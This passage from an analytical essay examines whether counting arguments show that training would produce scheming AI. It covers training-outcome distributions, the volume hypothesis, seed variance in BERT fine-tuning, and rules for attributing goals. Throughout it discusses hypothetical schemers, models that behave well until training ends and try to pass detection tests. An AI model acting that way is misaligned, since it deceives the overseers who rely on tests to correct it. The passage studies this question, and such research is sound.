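The engineer can estimate P(*A*) by training many times with fresh draws and recording how often the result falls in *A*.

The probabilities total 1 because every draw leads to exactly one result. No run ends in two separate sets of results, so the probabilities of separate sets add. A run that crashes also has to count as a result, or the total would fall short of 1. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) discard runs that don't fit the training data within a time limit, so their probabilities describe only successful runs.

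The probabilities come from a random-number generator that engineers built to behave like tossed coins or rolled dice, so the definition doesn't rely on the principle of indifference. The outcome distribution also doesn't depend on how we describe the finished networks, since writing them in other coordinates doesn't change which runs produced them. By definition, it matches what training produces. The distribution therefore passes three of the four tests, and the remaining one concerns goals. Nobody can read the probabilities off the architecture, so finding them requires running the training or proving something about it.

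### A recipe worked out by hand

The network with 27 settings is small enough to calculate its whole outcome distribution. It outputs 1 if *w*1*x*1 + *w*2*x*2 + *b* is above 0, and each parameter is −1, 0 or 1. Four settings fit the two training examples, which map (0,0) to 0 and (1,1) to 1. Each of the four computes a different function (OR, *x*1, *x*2 or AND), so counting settings gives each function a probability of 25 percent.

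We train this network with the *perceptron rule*, because the network's output jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope for gradient descent. When the network outputs 0 and should output 1, the rule adds the two inputs to their weights and adds 1 to *b*. When it outputs 1 and should output 0, the rule subtracts the same amounts. If a parameter goes above 1 or below −1, we reset it to that limit. We stop once the network gets both examples right.

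When all three parameters start at 0, the network wrongly outputs 0 for (1,1), so each parameter rises to 1. The network then wrongly outputs 1 for (0,0). Both inputs are 0, so only *b* changes, and the run ends at (1, 1, 0), which computes OR. A run that starts at (−1, 1, −1) also gets (1,1) wrong. The rule moves the parameters to (0, 2, 0), clipping turns the 2 into a 1, and the network now computes *x*2.

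Repeating this for all 27 starts, with each start equally likely, gives the third column of the table. The fourth column comes from the same calculation with a step size of 2, so each correction is twice as large before clipping. The order of the examples makes no difference in either case.

| Behaviour | Settings that fit | Starts that end there, step size 1 | Starts that end there, step size 2 |
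|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| *x*1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| *x*2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| **Total** | 4 | 27 | 27 |

With a step size of 1, AND has a probability of about 4 percent instead of 25 percent. The setting for AND has *b* = −1, but the rule lowers *b* only from 1 to 0, so a run can end at AND only if it starts there. With a step size of 2, the same correction lowers *b* from 1 to −1, and every run ends at AND except those that start at one of the three settings that already compute OR, *x*1 or *x*2.

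The predictions for new inputs change too. The probability that the trained network outputs 1 on (1,0) is 50 percent by counting, 67 percent with a step size of 1 and 7 percent with a step size of 2. The architecture, the examples and the starting distribution are the same in all three calculations. Changing the starting distribution would also change the probabilities. If every run started with all parameters at 0, a step size of 1 would give OR every time.

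### Reachable and likely

The repaired counting argument counts the goals that training can reach. In the example, both step sizes can reach the same four settings, but the probability of AND differs between them by a factor of 24. So knowing which outcomes are reachable tells us very little about how likely each one is.

In larger networks, reachability excludes almost nothing. If a run stops as soon as the network fits the data, every parameter setting that fits the data is reachable, because the run might start there. A Gaussian initialization gives some probability to every region of parameter space with nonzero volume, however strange the networks in it. That probability can be extremely small, as in the earlier estimate of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 for the neighbourhood of the language model Pythia 31M.

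Noise during training has a similar effect. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which heads for a minimum and then bounces around near it. It models the bouncing as a random process with a stationary distribution, so the share of time spent in each region settles to a fixed value in the long run. Suppose one parameter ends up with a normal distribution centred on 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so the parameter can exceed 4, but the probability that it does so at any given moment is less than 1 in 10^23.

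Real software gives the opposite answer if we take it literally. If the seed is a 32-bit number and everything else in the run is deterministic, there are at most 4,294,967,296 different runs, so nearly every setting of a large network is out of reach. A 64-bit seed would allow about four billion times as many runs, yet no engineer would expect the trained networks to behave differently because of it. The number of reachable settings can therefore change enormously with little effect on the probabilities that matter.

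A single seed that produced a schemer would prove that training can produce one, but to say that training probably will, we need to know what fraction of seeds produce schemers.

### The volume hypothesis

Nobody can follow every start of a large network, so it would be convenient if something easier to calculate gave the same probabilities. The obvious candidate is random drawing without training. Draw parameters from the initialization distribution, keep only the draws that fit the training data, and see how often each behaviour turns up. For a behaviour *f* that fits the data,

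share of *f* = P(*f*) / (the sum of P over all behaviours that fit the data),

where P(*f*) is the induced probability from before. If training picked outcomes in proportion to these shares, a claim about most training-compatible settings would also be a prediction about training.

The toy network breaks this rule, since its four behaviours have equal shares but unequal outcomes. In a real network, though, the shares may differ so much that distortions of this size hardly matter. Mingard and colleagues tested this by training between 10,000 and 1,000,000 small networks per experiment on a yes-or-no task. They counted two networks as having the same behaviour if they gave the same answers on a chosen test set. They estimated the shares separately, using the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks.

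The two sets of probabilities agreed well across several architectures, datasets and optimizers, including Adam. The shares varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. A small group of simple, accurate behaviours had the largest shares, and training mostly found those same behaviours. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of good generalization. The optimizer and settings such as the batch size caused smaller differences.

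Defenders of counting arguments could fairly say that, for common behaviours, weighing parameter settings would have given nearly the same answer. But the experiment covers only behaviours that appeared often enough to measure. A one-in-a-billion outcome will almost certainly not appear in a million runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the two methods agree on rare outcomes. The Gaussian process is also exact only for infinitely wide networks.

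There is a theoretical reason to hope for a match. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD to Langevin dynamics, a model from physics in which a particle drifts downhill while receiving random kicks. With the right noise level and enough time to move between valleys, the particle ends up in each valley with a probability proportional to the valley's evidence, which is larger for deep and wide valleys. SGD would do the same if its noise were also equally strong in every direction and at every point, but these conditions are demanding.

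Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested a related idea with a method they call guess-and-check, which draws parameters uniformly at random until a draw classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD. The idea, which later writers call the *volume hypothesis*, is that among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill a much larger volume than those that don't.

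The volume hypothesis is weaker than the claim that training picks outcomes in proportion to their shares of the volume. Two methods can reach the same average accuracy and still produce different networks, so evidence for the volume hypothesis isn't yet evidence that counting possible schemers would predict how likely training is to produce one.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for ReLU networks. It restricts the parameters to between −*M* and *M*, which keeps the volume finite, and draws uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the data. It assumes that a much smaller network could explain the data. That small network fits inside the large one in a huge number of ways, and together these copies take up far more volume than the settings that fit the data but generalize badly.

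Suppose the large network has ten layers of 100 units, and two layers of five units would be enough. Their bound on the number of examples needed is then 5 × 2 × 100 × 10 = 10,000, ignoring logarithms and constants. On the same basis, a bound based on the large network's VC dimension would be about 910,000 (over 91,000 parameters times ten layers). Madhow and Wang also show that the draw can still generalize when an adversary has corrupted some of the training labels and the network has to fit those labels too. But "generalize" here means agreeing with the truth on inputs from the same source as the training data, and a competent schemer would also do that.

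### Guessing against training

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison and found a flaw in it. They produced 2,000 small image classifiers with each method, all of which correctly sorted 16 training images into zeros and sevens. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8 percent. With a standard initialization, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3 percent.

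Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once every training image is classified correctly, the loss is already tiny, the gradients almost vanish and SGD practically stops. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer in these networks never changes the predicted category.

The effect of rescaling the weights is stronger evidence against proportional picking than the accuracy figures alone. Rescaling leaves every classifier's share unchanged, yet it moved SGD's average accuracy by almost 13 points, so training can't have followed the same shares in both cases. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly. SGD moved away from them, and in almost all cases accuracy on new images improved.

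These experiments are very small because guessing takes so many attempts. A classifier that answers at random gets 16 yes-or-no labels all right once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. With 600 images and ten categories, the chance of getting every label right is 1 in 10^600.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used simulation methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance, on four tasks. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally did at least as well as the networks that SGD found. This advantage was weaker in wider networks, so it may not carry over to large models.

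### Dividing up every setting

These two results seem to contradict each other. Pakman and colleagues, whose counts of networks with +1 and −1 parameters were described earlier, suspected that the amount of training data explains the difference. They counted the parameter settings that fit the training images perfectly, using 30, 300 and 600 images. Each time they noted the accuracy on new images at which this count peaks, because a random draw from these settings would almost certainly have an accuracy close to that value.

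They compared the peak with networks trained by gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step, and by SGD, which uses small batches. These are the accuracies on new images for their base model on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
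| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent beats random sampling by 30.2 points with 30 images and by 13.5 points with 600. The gap shrank with more data in most of the comparisons, across three architectures and two datasets. But in the deeper MNIST network, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that training matters most when data are scarce, and that as data increase, a typical network that fits them approaches the trained one. This reconciles the earlier experiments, but the errors in the table support it less firmly. With 30 images, a random network that fits the data makes about 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 images it makes about 2.2 times as many. Compared with a network trained by SGD, the ratio falls from about 1.6 to 1.4. Whether random fitting networks and trained ones are converging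 therefore depends on the optimizer and on how we measure the distance between them.

More important for a counting argument, gradient descent finds settings with 88.5 percent accuracy even though they are a very small minority of those that fit 600 images. They are rare because the count drops steeply away from the peak. Someone reasoning from "most training-compatible settings" would have predicted about 75 percent with great confidence.

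The networks are also very different from modern AI systems. The largest has 151,862 parameters, all of them +1 or −1, and even so one estimate took 645 hours. Pakman and colleagues say they wanted to isolate geometric effects, not to model large-scale training. It is also unclear how to extrapolate to larger networks, because the studies disagree about the effects of size. Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks did better under random sampling, while Peleg and Hein found hardly any change. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guess-and-check gets worse with width in matrix factorization, a simplified kind of network that multiplies matrices together. Greater depth helps guess-and-check in that setting but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

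Equal accuracy on a task also doesn't show that two methods produce the same kind of network. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam, on arithmetic with remainders. Both kinds had learned the task, but when they then had to memorize new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75 percent.

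### Path dependence

Shares describe where a run could end but not how it gets there. Training is *path-dependent* if the result depends on the route as well as on the merits of the possible end points. Training the toy network with a step size of 1 is path-dependent, because all four behaviours fit the data equally well and the starting point determines which one training produces.

Carlsmith divides the arguments about scheming into those about the model's final properties and those about the path training takes. The first group includes his counting argument and arguments about whether a schemer's goal is simpler or its extra reasoning slower. One argument in the second group is that a model might acquire a long-term goal early on, while that goal happens to earn enough reward, and start scheming only once it understands that it is in training. Another is that SGD might turn a non-schemer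 into a schemer because that is the easiest available way to raise the reward. This would require a series of small changes that each improve the reward, and Carlsmith questions whether such a series exists.

Timing can also make scheming less likely. Before a model understands its situation, it has no strategic reason to perform well, so training penalizes a schemer-like goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. Carlsmith adds that if training is path-dependent enough, it may matter whether the model lands on a schemer-like goal early. Two models can have the same final reward and be produced by the same number of parameter settings, yet have very different probabilities because training tends to follow a path to only one of them.

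The outcome distribution is well defined even when training is strongly path dependent, though it then spreads over several kinds of result. If the path hardly matters, nearly all the probability goes to one kind. Either way, we can't get the probabilities by counting the parameter settings that produce each result.

### Estimating the distribution from repeated runs

Repeating a training run with new random seeds shows how much the result depends on the path training takes. In the classic example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test questions.

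The next questions were about pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although the two sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent across runs. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random starting values of a small added output layer and in the random batching of the training examples.

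*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that these models split into two groups on a related set of questions. One group used sentence structure and did fairly well, while the other did something close to comparing lists of words and failed badly. The two groups also lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. Ordinary test scores did not distinguish them, so a single run with a good score couldn't have shown which rule the training process usually produces.

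Larger models don't necessarily vary less between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of further training for each of two sizes of BERT. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of this spread comes from the limited number of test questions. Correcting for that gives estimates of 0.21 and 2.08, so almost all of the larger model's variation came from differences between the runs. Results also vary for tiny networks trained by gradient descent. With 30 MNIST images, Pakman and colleagues report 46.2 ± 10.1 percent for their deeper network trained by SGD.

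The BERT runs all start from one pretrained model, so they sample only the variation from fine-tuning. A different pretraining seed might shift the whole distribution, and testing this would require repeating pretraining, the expensive stage.

If an outcome appears in *k* of *n* independent runs, the natural estimate of its probability is *k*/*n*. For example, 20 occurrences in 100 runs give an estimate of 20 percent, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

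If an outcome never appears in repeated runs, its estimated probability is 0, but its true probability may be higher. An outcome with probability *p* fails to appear in *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an upper bound with 95 percent confidence. None of McCoy and colleagues' 100 versions scored 90 percent on the swapped sentences, so the upper bound on the probability of such a version is about 3 percent. A bound of one in a million would take about three million runs. If repeated runs were the only evidence, supporting Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1 percent for schemers would take about 3,000 runs without a schemer.

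The largest models usually get one run, and 3/*n* is then greater than 1, so it can't serve as a bound. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent for an outcome that didn't happen. If the outcome did happen, a similar calculation gives a lower bound of 5 percent. This lower bound is valid only if the outcome was specified before the run, because every run produces some exact parameter setting that was extremely improbable beforehand.

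How much we can learn from one run about other seeds depends on how much the seed matters. Suppose someone puts the chance of a schemer at 25 percent. She may think that about one seed in four produces a schemer, in which case one run without a schemer leaves her estimate for the next seed at 25 percent. Or she may think there is a 25 percent chance that the recipe always produces schemers and a 75 percent chance that it never does, in which case one run settles the question for every seed. A single run can't show which view is closer to the truth, because that depends on how outcomes are distributed across seeds.

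All these bounds assume that somebody can recognize the outcome when it occurs. If a test detects only half of all schemers, the upper bound after *n* runs without a detection doubles to 6/*n*. The schemers that Carlsmith describes would try to pass the test.

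## From trained networks to goals

The outcome distribution gives probabilities to trained networks, but a claim about what AIs will want needs probabilities for goals. Getting from networks to goals takes an *attribution rule*, which assigns a goal, or the label "no goal", to every network. Then

P(goal *g*) = the total probability of all the networks to which the rule assigns *g*.

Each network gets exactly one label, so the probabilities of the labels add up to 1, just as the induced probabilities of behaviours did.

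The probability of a goal can depend heavily on the rule used to assign goals to trained networks, as the toy network shows. With a step size of 1, its 27 starting points led to OR ten times, to *x*1 and *x*2 eight times each, and to AND once. Suppose *x*1 is a red light, *x*2 is a green light, and an output of 1 presses a button. One rule might count a network as wanting to respond to red if it presses the button when only the red light is on. OR and *x*1 both do, so the probability of this goal is 18/27, or 67 percent. A stricter rule might also require the network not to press the button when only the green light is on. Then only *x*1 qualifies, and the probability is 30 percent. The architecture, training run and seeds are the same in both cases, and they give no reason to prefer either rule.

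### Splitting a goal into variants

Once a rule is fixed, dividing a goal into finer variants doesn't change its total probability. Suppose 2 percent of a recipe's runs produce a network that wants paperclips, and we then divide this goal into a thousand variants by the length, colour and thickness of the wire. Every paperclip network falls under exactly one variant, so the variants' probabilities still add up to 2 percent.

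A uniform count over goals, by contrast, depends on how the goals are divided. If paperclips are one of ten goals on a list, they get 10 percent. After the split, the list has 1,009 goals, of which 1,000 concern paperclips, so paperclips get 99 percent, even though nothing about any AI has changed.

This weakens the argument that schemers are likely because a schemer can have almost any goal. Adding possible long-term goals to a list doesn't make schemers more likely unless some training runs produce networks with those goals. If another 2 percent of runs produced networks that want staples, the total for schemer-like goals would rise by 2 percentage points, but somebody has to find those runs or give a reason to expect them.

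*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares counting goals to drawing a map. A Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and projecting complicated minds onto a simple space of goals can distort proportions just as badly. One commenter offers AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with a slot for its value function, as a case where the projection seems harmless. If random bit strings, weighted by length, fill the slot, the commenter would bet at 999,999 to 1 that the agent won't spend its time building anime catgirls. The post's author accepts the gist but suspects that no single way to encode value functions is privileged.

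The bet is reasonable, and it is easy to state because we can identify AIXI's goal by reading the slot that holds it, whereas nobody has labelled such a slot in a trained neural network.

### Many reward functions, one behaviour

The most exact results about how much behaviour reveals about goals come from reinforcement learning. There, a goal is a *reward function* *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′. A *policy* specifies an action for each state. An optimal policy maximises expected total reward, where a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t* and γ is between 0 and 1. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward function from behaviour.

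In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified degeneracy as a key issue. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

Even rewards that aren't trivial come in large families. The simplest change is *scaling*:

*R*2 = *c* × *R*1, for any positive number *c*.

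Doubling every reward doubles the total for every plan, so the best plan stays the best. *Potential-based shaping* changes the reward more drastically:

*R*2(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*1(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ × Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it is zero in states where the task has ended.

For example, a robot can walk from a bedroom to a hallway and from there to a coin, which ends the task. The original reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Let Φ be 5 in the hallway and 0 elsewhere. Entering the hallway then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and going from there to the coin earns 10 − 5 = 5. The plan is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as before. Going into the hallway and back earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, again as before. The new reward seems to favor entering the hallway and discourage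 leaving it, but a robot that maximizes it does exactly what it would do under the original reward. In general, the added terms cancel along any path except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every plan.

An attribution rule can handle scaling and shaping by treating all reward functions that differ only in these ways as one goal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that the reward often doesn't need to be identified uniquely, because all the candidates may lead to the same outcome. They work out exactly which changes to the reward each kind of evidence leaves open. Watching an optimal policy leaves open more changes than scaling and shaping. Watching an agent that makes random mistakes, but makes them less often when they lose more reward, leaves fewer open, because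 the frequency of its mistakes reveals how strong its preferences are.

The ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button opens a red door or a blue door with equal probability, and staying put earns 3. One agent values the red room at 10 and the blue room at 0. Another has the opposite values, and a third values both rooms at 5. All three expect 5 from the button, so all three press it. If the button is rewired to always open the red door, the second agent expects 0 and stops pressing. Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution* for changing the rewards of the possible outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. They prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the original behaviour is compatible with any expected reward in the new environment.

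The theorem applies only if rewards depend on the state the agent reaches, not just on the current state and action. It concerns what the evidence rules out, so it doesn't predict that a trained network would have a strange reward function. Still, treating the three button-pressers as having one goal is harmless in training but wrong after the rewiring, so how finely a rule should divide goals depends on which environments matter.

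More varied evidence helps identify an agent's reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward, but they offer a way to resolve the ambiguity for agents whose objective also includes a bonus for randomness. Skalse and colleagues report that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

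### Opposite goals with the same behaviour

All of this assumes that the agent pursues its reward competently, or with a known kind of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*), where the *planner* *p* turns the reward *R* into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both *p* and *R*.

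"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof picks a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. For example, a network that reliably collects gold coins might want them and plan well, want to avoid them and always choose the worst plan for doing so, or have no preferences and follow a fixed routine.

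Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler pairs, as measured by the length of the shortest program, does not exclude the strange ones. Only a few extra instructions turn (*p*, *R*) into a pair with the opposite reward and a planner that reverses its input, so the two pairs are about equally simple. The fixed routine with zero reward is among the simplest pairs, because it contains little beyond the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally that a sensible account of a human's biases and values would require a considerably longer program. As with Solomonoff's weights, these results depend on the choice of programming language.

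They conclude that people who infer each other's wishes must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour) that observation alone can't supply. They had humans in mind, but the theorem covers any policy. People are right to dismiss the idea that a network skilled at collecting coins hates them, but they do so by assuming something about how agents work, which neither the network's behaviour nor its parameter count provides. The theorem doesn't cover evidence from inside the network, which might show that it computes the value of each plan and picks the plan with the highest value.

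### Untested inputs and different prompts

A rule that attributes goals based on behaviour also needs a set of inputs on which to examine that behaviour. On the original levels, such a rule would have assigned the same goal to the video-game network that learned to go right and to one that sought the coin. The two behave differently when the coin is moved, but there are always more inputs than anyone can test, and the rule ignores any differences on the untested ones.

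Language models raise a further difficulty, because one model can pursue different goals under different prompts. An instruction works a little like AIXI's slot. If a user changes "persuade the reader to vote yes" to "persuade the reader to vote no", the model pursues the opposite goal with the same parameters. So a goal may be a property of the network and its context together.

The probability of a harmful goal can depend heavily on whether we count networks or pairs of a network and a prompt. Suppose every network from a training recipe behaves well on 999 prompts in every thousand and pursues a harmful goal on the remaining one. Then 100 percent of the networks have a harmful goal in some context, but the network pursues it in only 0.1 percent of the pairs. The second figure also requires a probability distribution over prompts, which the training recipe doesn't contain because users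 write the prompts after training. If somebody searches for the harmful prompts, the 0.1 percent figure no longer predicts how often the harmful goal will appear.

### Are goals causes or summaries?

Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, trace part of the dispute about scheming to a disagreement over what goals are. They reject what they call *goal realism*, the view that a goal is a real thing inside the AI that explains its behaviour. They prefer *goal reductionism*, which treats talk about goals as a way of categorizing patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many habits that different contexts activate, and people may find it convenient to sum them up as a goal.

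They take their picture of realism from Carlsmith. He writes that some people analyze schemers as though a model had a "goal-achieving engine" cleanly separable from its "goal slot", so that changing the slot's contents would immediately redirect the engine to a new purpose. He doesn't commit himself to this view in that passage.

Belrose and Pope doubt that SGD would produce such a separation. They cite Beren Millidge, who argues that full flexibility is inefficient because the engine has to keep information that is useless for the current goal in case another goal needs it. Training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. This is a good reason not to assume a clean slot. The argument is weaker for systems trained to follow a huge variety of instructions, since flexibility is then part of the task.

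Their second argument is that an internal objective may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes *N* plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each plan leads to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Someone who reads the code might say that the system wants to avoid lawsuits, but with a very large *N*, Belrose and Pope expect it to pick plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect a clever plot against the hospital's lawyers, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and they see no reason it would give a plot the best score.

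The example shows that a rule based on internals and a rule based on behaviour can label the same system differently. It is weaker evidence that internal goals never matter. Belrose and Pope concede in a footnote that real systems of this kind would be very unlikely to work by a single round of random search, though they expect the same basic dynamics. Carlsmith replies with the example of a person who buys a flight to New York because she wants to go there, has a representation of that goal, and sees how the ticket achieves it. He thinks an AI that reasons this way about explicit goals meets a fairly demanding standard of goal-directedness. He also grants that if models have goals only in a thin sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis.

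An old version of this dispute concerns frogs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because in its environment the dots are usually flies and both aims feed it equally well. He counted this against the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, answer that the frog has no precise inner aim for selection to determine. They argue that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations the frogs are likely to meet, and they think the same holds for SGD.

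That argument is persuasive for frogs in ponds, but for AI the word "likely" is a problem, because training may contain no situation in which a model could successfully seize power. A reductionist who avoids talking about inner aims still has to ask what the model would do in that situation. Belrose and Pope accept that such questions remain open, including which of the many contradictory patterns in the training data will influence a model in unfamiliar circumstances.

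The two views are closer than their names suggest. Matthew Barnett objected that even a reductionist can sensibly say that AIs want things, just as people say it of each other. Belrose replied that she and Pope didn't mean to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. She has elsewhere called goals "somewhat useful fictions" for predicting behaviour.

The difference matters for the measure, though. If goals are internal causes, there is a correct attribution rule, and finding it requires understanding how networks work inside. The measure over goals is then the distribution, across seeds, of the contents of the slot or its messier equivalent. If goals are summaries, several rules may describe the same network about equally well, and the measure over goals can't contain more information than the measure over behaviours. Belrose and Pope say that a goal can't change without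 some change in behaviour in some possible scenario. A coin-lover with a good planner and a coin-hater with a reversed planner behave identically in every scenario, so on Belrose and Pope's view their goals don't differ, though a realist can insist that they do.

Belrose and Pope also note that what someone's goal is about might change with outside circumstances even if their brain stays the same. If so, a network's parameters alone don't determine its goal, and the rule that maps networks to goals also needs facts about their surroundings.

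### Huemer's restriction

Realism about goals might seem to rescue the counting argument. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), Michael Huemer proposes to repair the principle of indifference by applying it only at the most basic level of explanation, a restriction he calls the Explanatory Priority Proviso. On his account, causes count as more basic than their effects, earlier events as more basic than later ones, and parts as more basic than wholes.

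In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, and switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Treating "on" and "off" as equally likely gives red a probability of 1/2, while treating the three colours as equally likely gives it 1/3. Huemer prefers 1/3 because the marble's colour determines whether the lamp is on.

Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's restriction, but they recognise that it could separate the argument for scheming from the argument for overfitting. If goals explain behaviour, the restriction might allow equal probabilities for goals but not for behaviours. The failed prediction that networks overfit would then not count against the argument for schemers. Belrose and Pope argue against goal realism to block this defence. Carlsmith says he hasn't heard much reason to accept Huemer's restriction.

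But the route looks closed even if goal realism is true, because the goal itself has an explanation. Training set the contents of the slot, and the seed and the recipe determined the result of training, so goals are at best an intermediate level of explanation. Another of Huemer's examples is closely analogous. An artificial brain is in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasurable and the rest are neutral. Equal weight on the three kinds of feeling gives pain a probability of 1/3. Huemer says the right answer is 100,000/4,000,000, or 2.5 percent, because physical states determine feelings. A network's parameters determine its goals in roughly the same way.

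The principle of indifference gives possibilities equal weight only when there is no known reason to favor one over another. It doesn't justify equal weight on parameter settings, because the seed and the training recipe explain which setting a run reaches. We are therefore left with the distribution of training outcomes, which doesn't need the principle, together with a rule for attributing goals to trained networks.

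Huemer's discussion of laws of nature parallels the dispute about goals. If laws govern events, he applies indifference to the possible chances of an outcome, and after 98 occurrences of A in a row, the probability of another A is 99 percent. If laws only summarize events, under the proviso he applies indifference to sequences of events, and the probability of another A stays at 50 percent. Someone who treats goals as summaries but still spreads probability evenly over complete behaviours cannot learn from past cases either, the same problem that made the addition tables a bad guide to real networks. Belrose and Pope avoid this by also rejecting indifference over behaviours.

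In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson objects that the problem of description comes back at the basic level. Huemer's calculation assumes that the chance of A stays the same over time. Huemer tries to relax this by giving some probability to the chance being stable and the rest to its not being stable. Smithson adds a third possibility, in which the chance is stable through the observations made so far and zero afterwards. This fits the past exactly as well as a stable chance does. If the stable chance, the sudden drop and everything else each start with a probability of 1/3, then after 98 occurrences of A the probability of another is about 49.5 percent, compared with 99 percent in the simple calculation.

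The added hypothesis looks much like a schemer that behaves well until training ends. Training data can't change the odds between that schemer and a well-behaved rival either.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A usable attribution rule would need a procedure that anyone could apply to a network. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to providing one, with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The score follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's position that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. It therefore fits the reductionist view and makes it precise.

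Their main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse moves one way and gets the cheese or doesn't. The candidate goal is a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every level of success the mouse could have, take the most random policy that reaches that level. This gives a range of predictions, from a mouse that never gets the cheese to one that always does.
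2. Find the prediction that best fits what the mouse actually does, using the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves.
3. Subtract the same average for a prediction of pure chance.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time gets −0.50 in the second step. Pure chance gets log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

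The score handles some of the earlier problems. Doubling the utility doesn't change its value, but it does change the fit under an older method that plugs the utility straight into a formula for behaviour. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, that fit improves from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse wanted the cheese more. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect.

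Their invariance result covers negative multiples too, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it. They mention that one could give a negative sign to any policy that does worse than chance. This would be sensible, but it relies on the idea that agents pursue what they want, which is a small normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

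The score also depends on the test situations, even when the behavior stays the same. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for wanting cheese if the cheese is on the left half the time, 0.37 if it is there 90 percent of the time, and 0.69 if it is always there. For the goal "be on the left", the mouse scores 0.69 in all three cases.

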